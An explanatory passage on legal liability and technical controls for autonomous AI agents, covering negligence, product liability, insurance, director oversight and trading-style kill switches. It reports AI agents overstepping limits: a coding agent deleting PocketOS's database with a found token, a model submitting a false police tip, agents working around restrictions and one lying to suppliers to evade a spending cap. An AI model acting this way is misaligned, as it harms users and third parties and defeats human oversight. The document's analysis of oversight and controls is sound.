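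A claimant may also be able to prove breach but not causation. If the check stopped only 40% of false reports, it would still prevent $72,000 of harm at a cost of $40,000, so leaving it out would still be careless. But a claimant has to show that the check would probably have stopped the particular report that hurt her. Without other evidence, a 40% chance isn't enough, so the retailer could win every case despite being careless for years.

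Courts look beyond this calculation, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. A court could similarly reject a retailer's argument that no other shop checks its news feed.

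### What California stops a defendant from arguing

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section removes only that defence. A defendant can still raise any other, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can still show that another person or entity was partly at fault. So in California the retailer couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent cancelled the orders by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable retailer would have foreseen the cancellation, or that the news service should pay part of the damages because it published a false report.

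In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant winning with the argument the bill bans. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's chatbot case, which the airline lost. The committee also stressed that claimants still have to prove every element of their case. The bill's opponents, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The Act as passed expressly protects arguments on those three issues.

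The law's ban could matter when a jury divides up the blame, even if the banned argument may seem harmless. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the AI, the victim would lose 40% of those damages, because the AI has no money to pay them. The Act lets a defendant argue that another "person or entity" was at fault, but an AI agent is presumably neither.

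The banned argument won't always be easy to tell apart from the permitted ones. A defendant who says "the agent did something nobody told it to do" comes close to the banned defence, but that is also a natural way to start an argument about foreseeability. Judges will probably have to let juries hear the statement and then tell them what they can use it for.

### Liability without carelessness

If the retailer had bought the check and tested its agent, and a false report got through anyway, a negligence claim would probably fail, but a strict liability claim might succeed. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes two American forms of strict liability that might apply to AI. A commercial seller is strictly liable for injuries from a product with a defective design, manufacture or warning. A company is also strictly liable for foreseeable harm from an unusual activity that stays highly risky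 even when everyone takes reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives, but changing shop prices is not that kind of activity.

A product claim is more promising, but American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead because its app could be a product. Claimants therefore tend to plead several legal theories at once. The ten counts in the State of Florida's 2026 suit against OpenAI include negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

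In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for physical products, and the Law Commission is reviewing how the Act should treat pure software. For now, if nobody was at fault and no contract applies, the taskforce says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning on the victim.

The EU has gone further with Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The main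 defendant is the manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version, so a deployer that extensively retrains an agent might count as one.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product defective. It must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The manufacturer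 can rebut any of these presumptions.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data used for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

Almost nothing that the retailer's agent did at 02:12 would therefore qualify, because the suppliers are companies and the customers who paid more lost only money. The neighbour could claim for her burned furniture, most obviously from the charger's manufacturer, since the charger was plainly defective. A claim against the agent's developer would be harder to prove, because she would have to show that an agent that misfiles one safety email in thousands is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

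A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault. It covered damage caused by an AI system's output or failure to produce one, whatever the system's level of risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive executive summary*. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the output. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who has lost only money because of a company's agent therefore still depends on national law, which varies between member states.

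### Dividing the bill

The neighbour will probably sue the retailer first, because it sold the charger. The retailer will then look for someone to share the cost.

The firm that trained the underlying model is unlikely to have to pay much. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model will rarely owe a duty for uses it couldn't foresee or that others hadn't tested enough, because people use such models in so many ways. The firm that built the purchasing agent is more exposed, because it knew what the agent was for. It can acquire a duty by issuing updates to fix safety problems. A&O Shearman call this somewhat surprising, since it seems to punish a developer for being helpful. But they think developers have little incentive to stop updating, because leaving a known fault in place is also likely to lead to a claim.

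Firms that build on another company's model are in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle", because their customers want promises that the agent will work and the model's developer won't make the same promises to the firms. Suppose the agent's supplier agrees to indemnify the retailer (cover its losses from certain claims) but caps the amount at a year's fees of $60,000. If the false report about the port costs the retailer $200,000, the retailer bears at least $140,000. Caps like this are common in software contracts. Several large AI companies indemnify business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but that doesn't cover a retailer's losses when its agent cancels the wrong orders.

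A deployer can also be liable when another firm made the mistake. A hospital owes its patients a duty that it can't delegate. The taskforce says an NHS trust could therefore be liable for a fault in another firm's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable care. The trust would have to pay the patient and then claim a contribution from the developer.

Claimants may also be partly to blame. A supplier may recover less if it saw an implausible cancellation at 02:12 and shipped nothing for three weeks without phoning, because it should have tried to limit its loss. In negligence claims, the taskforce expects lower damages mainly for businesses that ignored an AI system's warnings or did nothing when errors first appeared.

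*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a claimant can sue the software supplier directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened candidates with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and in July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the hiring to it. This doesn't conflict with the rule that software can't be a legal agent, because the alleged agent is the company.

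In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. The case is a serious but narrow warning to suppliers whose software makes decisions for customers, because the word "agent" is in the discrimination statutes and the haulier has no such statute to rely on.

In 2026, some insurance against the remaining losses became harder to get. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for its directors' and professional liability policies. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions,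 and some sell separate cover for AI failures, as Munich Re has done since 2018.

If the retailer's policy had the Verisk exclusion, its insurer would say that the neighbour's fire arose from an AI agent misfiling an email, and the retailer would say that it arose from a charger. Both would be right, but courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, which would help the insurer. The exclusion wouldn't affect the cancelled orders, because ordinary liability policies don't cover broken contracts. A shop whose stock software runs on fixed rules would keep its cover, because that software isn't generative AI.

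### American enforcement without new rules

The Trump administration would rather leave AI safety to lawsuits than write new rules, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law works better than new rules.

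Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, made a similar case at a Reuters event on 25 September. He objected to companies describing AI agents as people who had gone "rogue". He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan connects the speech with a formal FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR. He expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised an agent's task and what limits applied.

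Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, notes that no statute, rule or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks. Ferguson had said that logs tend to show agents doing what people told them, but Brinsa raises a case that doesn't fit this well. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke written safety rules and deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent never went beyond the access it had, though, and a negligence lawyer would ask who left a credential with full deletion rights where the agent could find it.

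Ferguson's record suggests that he wouldn't hold developers liable for everything. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought a supplier was at fault only if it knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the tool unlawfully. The FTC set aside the order against Rytr in December 2025.

The most important test so far is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old legal ideas, unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards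 and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A public nuisance is a wrong that interferes with the rights of a whole community, and the state can ask a court to make the defendant put it right.

Neither idea requires the state to prove what any agent intended. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says the wrong lay in people's earlier decisions about how to test the models, which protections to leave off and how closely to monitor them. This is consistent with AB 316, under which OpenAI couldn't argue that the agents acted by themselves but could argue that it didn't foresee the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations. If California wins, it could obtain penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change how it works, but the suit isn't a claim by Hugging Face for damages.

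Four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law that month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order but no damages.

### Whether existing law is enough

One argument for relying on existing law is that it has adapted to new machines before. The taskforce expects English judges to extend the old principles by analogy, one case at a time. Existing law can also be practical to apply. In the case discussed in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026), California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez thinks this approach fails for an agent that has copied itself to a rented server and pays its own bills, though he knows of no documented example.

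An essay in Noema argues that a developer is liable for negligence only if it omitted a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. A developer that runs all the standard tests would therefore be unlikely to pay, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this is slightly overstated, because a whole industry can be careless. But to prove that, a claimant must show that a better precaution existed, and for AI agents there may not be one.

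Intent is a second problem. The main American hacking law applies to people who access a computer intentionally, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws, civil and criminal, don't extend easily to autonomous agents. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and yet "no one could be liable under current law". His warning is a fair description of laws that require intent, but it is too sweeping for civil claims in general, because negligence doesn't require intent.

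English and American lawyers may also disagree about whether a company should answer for its AI agent as an employer answers for an employee, even when the company is not at fault. Whittaker explains that English law doesn't allow this, because an AI is not a legal person and so can't commit the wrong. *Insuring emerging risks* suggests that American courts could plausibly extend the employer's rule to AI agents. If they did, the neighbour could avoid most of the argument about who designed what, but she would still need a way to judge whether the agent had behaved wrongly.

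Congress has two proposals before it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard close to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

The best argument for going as far as Trahan's draft is economic. With the second-source check in place, false reports would still cost other people about $28,000 a year, and the retailer would owe them nothing in negligence because it had been careful. If running the agent overnight earns the retailer $20,000 a year after its own costs, the retailer will keep running it, even though the practice does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the retailer would have to pay the $28,000, so it would switch the agent off at night.

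But the deployer makes that decision, and Trahan's draft would make the developer pay, even though the developer doesn't know how much the retailer earns overnight or how many suppliers the retailer could hurt. The developer could raise its prices to cover the risk, but careful retailers would then pay for careless ones unless the developer could tell them apart. Strict liability also depends on somebody being able to pay. Blycha and colleagues warn that it could deter companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the exposure.

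Britain has tried another arrangement for self-driving cars. The European think tank interface points out that the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and that the responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. For injuries, the car's insurer pays the victim first and then recovers what it can from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to work out which firm wrote the faulty code. This works because motorists had to carry insurance long before cars could drive themselves. Companies that use AI agents have no comparable general duty to insure, and some of their insurers are now excluding AI from their policies.

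## Controls on responses too fast for a person to review

A company that can't count on an insurer to pay has more reason to keep the damage from an automated response small. Even if no one approves the response, the company can set limits beforehand on what the software may do and monitor it while it runs. If something goes wrong, the company can stop the software, reverse what can still be reversed, and use its records to find the cause.

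Stock trading firms have used such controls the longest, because their software sends orders faster than anyone could read them. The best-documented failure among these firms happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that lacked several of these controls and had others that didn't work.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. It is a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, and Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

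The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A "yes" ran the new code on servers that had it, but ran Power Peg on servers that still had the old code.

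Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it.

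Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

Seven servers then processed the new orders correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded, because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more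 than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

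The router kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made the problem worse, because those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC blamed the firm for having no procedure that would have caught the technician's mistake. In the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, the technician would have taken the blame. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally quoted prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

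### The cost of each minute

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $50 million if it had found the fault and disconnected the router within five minutes. The loss might have been smaller still, since the engineers' failed fix probably made losses per minute higher later on.

The same calculation works for any harm that builds up until someone stops it:

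maximum loss = loss rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

A hard limit, which software enforces without waiting for a person, can end the loss sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so a hard limit of $2 million would have stopped the trading in about a second. That might have been too strict for ordinary business, but even a limit of $200 million would have stopped the trading after about 80 seconds. The loss would then have been about $14 million, if those positions had lost money at the same rate as the rest.

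Knight's staff could see when the market opened that something was wrong, but they kept the router connected while they looked for the cause. The SEC said they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such guidance, an engineer could have stopped the router first and investigated afterwards.

Some responses do all their damage before anyone can react. Suppose the retailer's agent cancels 40 orders between 02:10 and 02:12, and each cancellation costs $15,000. An alert that wakes an engineer at 02:13 would prevent none of the $600,000 loss, but a hard limit of five cancellations a night would keep it to $75,000. Losses from the price increases build more slowly. If they lose the retailer $1,500 an hour in sales, reversing them at 02:30 instead of 08:00 saves about $8,000. The retailer therefore needs a hard limit on cancellations but can rely on monitoring for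 prices.

### What trading rules require

Knight's failures violated a rule that the SEC had adopted almost two years earlier. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection to it.

The rule requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset financial limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or have an obviously wrong price or size. A person doesn't have to approve each order. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm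 had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it was an unintentional drafting error.

The SEC (2013) said its case against Knight was the first it had brought under the rule. The agency didn't have to prove that anyone had intended or foreseen the events of 1 August, because having inadequate controls was itself the violation.

The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was probably the stronger incentive to improve. Companies have less incentive to improve when other people bear the losses. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

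The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, is more detailed. Firms must test trading software before first use and after any substantial update, and check that their systems can handle twice their recent peak volume. Software must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before the order leaves the firm. Firms must also limit how many messages they send and how often a strategy can repeat automatically, and a working limit on repetition might well have stopped Power Peg.

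Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every market where it trades. The firm should therefore always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. But a kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have had to sell or buy back everything it had traded by then.

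After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, European regulators examined how firms were applying these limits. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had limits, but that their practices varied and weren't always robust. The briefing is non-binding guidance for national regulators on what to look for.

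The regulators' guidance, issued fourteen years after Knight's losses, separates "hard blocks", which traders can't override on their own, from "soft blocks", which warn a trader who may then go ahead. A trader must not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Firms should also check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to prevent "possible loops of the executing algorithm".

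Some firms use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional software then often acts on without human intervention. ESMA also expects these firms to take the risks of AI-generated signals into account when they set their limits. It suggests they consider testing again after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for it and needs to be able to switch it off without the supplier's consent.

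Trading counts as algorithmic if software sets the price, quantity or timing of orders, so a firm can't avoid these rules by having a trader approve each one. Firms therefore have less reason under the trading rules than under Article 22 of the GDPR to add a reviewer who changes nothing.

### One command at PocketOS

Trading limits are relatively easy to write because every order has a price and a quantity. Limits are harder to write for an AI agent with a browser, an email account and access to a company's files, because it can do things that nobody has thought to restrict.

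In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of its user, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

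To do this the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. With a single command the agent deleted the live database and the backups that Railway stored on the same volume.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data was gone in nine seconds. The next morning, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

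Railway later recovered the data. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Faster monitoring would hardly have helped, because the agent did the harm in a single action. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, and the 48-hour delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse. Crane concluded that written rules like the ones the agent broke are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

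He also asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer, which he calls a confession. The answer lists the rules the agent had broken. But a language model can write a convincing explanation of almost anything, so the record of the agent's commands is better evidence of what happened.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

In July 2026 Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site didn't give one.

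Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic didn't find the tip in its test logs until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

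Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this case and similar ones had minimal real-world impact. That seems accurate, but Anthropic's controls were not what limited the impact. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic looked at its logs.

Anthropic had a record of the problem well before anyone acted on it, as Knight did with its 97 emails. A record speeds up detection only if a person or another program checks it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

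### Controls for an agent

Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents, from IMDA, is among the more practical official guidelines. It advises companies to give agents only the tools and data their tasks require, have a person approve significant steps such as irreversible ones, test agents before launch, and have a way to take them offline. The framework is voluntary, and a company that wants its agent to work overnight still has to decide what happens when nobody is awake to approve a step.

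Narrow permissions limit the worst case more than any other control. Listing what an agent may do is usually safer than listing what it may not, because people will forget to prohibit something. Anthropic's instructions prohibited several kinds of action but didn't mention submitting forms. If the instructions had allowed the model to submit forms only on test sites, and software had enforced this, the tip would not have reached the police. But an agent with narrow permissions can do less, and staff may widen the permissions whenever it gets stuck.

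Spending caps limit the damage from actions that the agent is allowed to take. Software outside the agent has to enforce the caps, both on each transaction and on the total. With only a cap of $10,000 per order, an agent that can place a hundred orders can still spend $1 million.

An agent may also look for another way to reach its goal. According to Fortune, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The agent that lied to suppliers to get round its cap did the same. The retailer could prevent this by requiring the agent to use fixed templates for supplier emails, or by using software to hold any email that mentions payment or cancellation.

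Checking a trigger against a second source protects only against false triggers, and only if the sources are independent. Two news sites that copy the same agency report are effectively one source. To confirm a port closure, the retailer could instead check whether ships are still docking. A second source would not have helped Knight, whose customers' orders were genuine, or PocketOS, where the credential really didn't match.

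Delay is most useful for steps that are hard to reverse. Suppose that by 08:00 a manager can find out whether the port has really closed. If acting on a false report would cost D, and waiting when the report is true would cost C, waiting is cheaper on average when the probability that the report is false is greater than:

C ÷ (C + D)

For the 40 cancellations, D is $600,000. If waiting until morning would cost $30,000 when the port really has closed, the retailer should wait whenever the report is more than about 5% likely to be false. For the price increases, acting on a false report would lose about $8,700 in sales by 08:00, while waiting on a true one might lose $12,000 because goods were sold too cheaply. The retailer should wait only if the report is more than 58% likely to be false. So for most reports it makes sense to let the agent change prices immediately but to hold the cancellations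 until morning.

Logs should record what the agent read and did, its instructions and permissions, and its software version. Each agent needs its own identity in those logs. Knight's staff lost time because one account mixed positions from several sources, and a retailer whose five agents share a login could have the same problem.

### When stopping does harm

Controls also stop good responses. A limit based on ordinary nights is most likely to take effect on an unusual night, when acting quickly may be most valuable. If the port really closes, the retailer's agent reaches its limit after five cancellations, and the other 35 orders wait until morning while competitors rearrange their deliveries.

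In some businesses, even a short delay would make a response useless. A bank, for example, has to stop a fraudulent payment before the money leaves the account. Its software can still choose a less drastic action, such as holding the payment for an hour instead of closing the account. If the customer turns out to be genuine, the bank can release the money, though the customer may have missed a deadline by then.

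A stop can also leave a job half finished. Suppose the retailer's agent plans to cancel orders with one supplier and replace them with orders from another. If a kill switch stops the agent after it cancels the old orders but before it places the new ones, the retailer has no stock coming from either supplier. A trading firm that stops suddenly may be left holding shares whose price is falling. It also stops quoting prices to other traders, which can add to a wider crash.

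Companies often return to an earlier version of their software when an update goes wrong, but Knight's engineers made the problem worse when they removed the new code. A company therefore has to decide in advance what state its systems should be in after a stop, and test that they can reach it.

Engineers may also hesitate to stop a profitable system, particularly if they expect more blame for a needless shutdown than for waiting another five minutes. A company can make the decision easier by writing down when engineers must stop the system and promising not to punish them for false alarms. The company then has to accept the cost of some unnecessary stops, which an on-call engineer can't decide on its behalf.

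## What directors and managers answer for

An on-call engineer can't decide how many needless shutdowns the retailer will accept, but her managers and the board of directors can. The company's liability doesn't settle whether any of these people must answer for that choice. If a court orders the retailer to pay a supplier, the money comes from the company, so the shareholders bear the cost and nobody who works there has to pay.

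When an employee makes a bad decision, the company can start with her and work upwards, asking who told her to do it and who should have stopped her. No employee made the decision at 02:12, so an investigator has to start with the people who bought the agent, set its limits and were supposed to supervise it. *Self-Driving Corporations?* (Armour and Eidenmüller, 2020) predicted this effect of automation. As software takes over routine decisions, people are increasingly left with choices about how to set it up and test it, and those choices can affect the whole business.

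Outsiders rarely have a claim against a director personally. English law can make a director liable for helping to bring about the company's wrong, but the UK Supreme Court held in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a trade mark case, that the director must know the facts that make the act wrongful. That night, none of the retailer's directors knew it was selling dangerous chargers. Directors owe their main duties to the company, so the people who hold them to account are usually shareholders suing on its behalf. Any damages go to the company, so the neighbour with the burned flat gets nothing.

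### Delaware's duty to keep watch

In the 1990s Caremark, an American healthcare company, paid more than $250 million in fines and settlements over its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the business. An older Delaware ruling had let directors trust their employees unless they had reason to suspect wrongdoing. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen held that directors must also try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them in time. He saw almost no evidence against Caremark's directors, so he approved a settlement under which they paid nothing.

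*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes two ways directors can breach this duty. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. Either way, shareholders must show more than carelessness. They must show bad faith, which means roughly that the directors knew they weren't doing their job or never tried to do it. Most large Delaware companies also have a clause in their charter, or founding document, that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but such a clause can't excuse bad faith.

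Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after three people died in an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, but that the board didn't discuss the problem until after the first recall, in February 2015. A lower court dismissed the claim, noting that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and an outside safety auditor.

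The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, wrote that the managers' safety procedures didn't show that the board had its own system. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report on it, although food safety was "essential and mission critical" to a company that made little except ice cream. Directors only have to make a genuine effort, so the court did not ask whether a better system would have saved anyone. Strine contrasted Blue Bell with a bank that had paid $50 million in fines but whose directors escaped liability because they had put real resources into compliance.

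The Blue Bell case went to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first trial of a *Caremark* claim, thirty years after the original ruling. When the trial ended in March, the article said the directors were very likely to win, even though the court had seemed skeptical of their testimony about how warnings reached them.

Few claims survive an early motion to dismiss, but those that do can be expensive. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a judge let shareholders sue because the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. By then the board had created a safety committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew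 out of a Boeing aircraft in flight, and shareholders sued again, citing dozens of warnings. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the court dismissed this suit in August because the board now had robust reporting and had used its judgment about the risks.

Officers, the executives who run a company from day to day, owe the duty too. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) concerned claims that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The judge held that officers must gather information about their own areas and either deal with warning signs or report them upwards. An officer can't ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law, even if it concerns another department. Here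 too, shareholders have to prove bad faith.

The claim against the McDonald's executive later failed for a different reason. It belonged to the company, so the shareholders first had to ask the board to bring it, unless they could show that asking would be futile. They hadn't asked, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*.

### A board that never asked

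Suppose the retailer's directors approved the purchase of the agent and never asked what it was allowed to do. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have begun to bring such claims elsewhere. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that a suit in California accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings that Google was unlawfully training AI on creative works and voiceprints. That suit concerns training data, not anything the software did by itself, so the older cases are still the best guide for the retailer.

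The directors probably won't be held liable for the 4,000 prices and the cancelled orders. The claims against directors that courts allow to proceed tend to involve safety or breaking the law, and the retailer's losses that night were ordinary business losses. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors even though the bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

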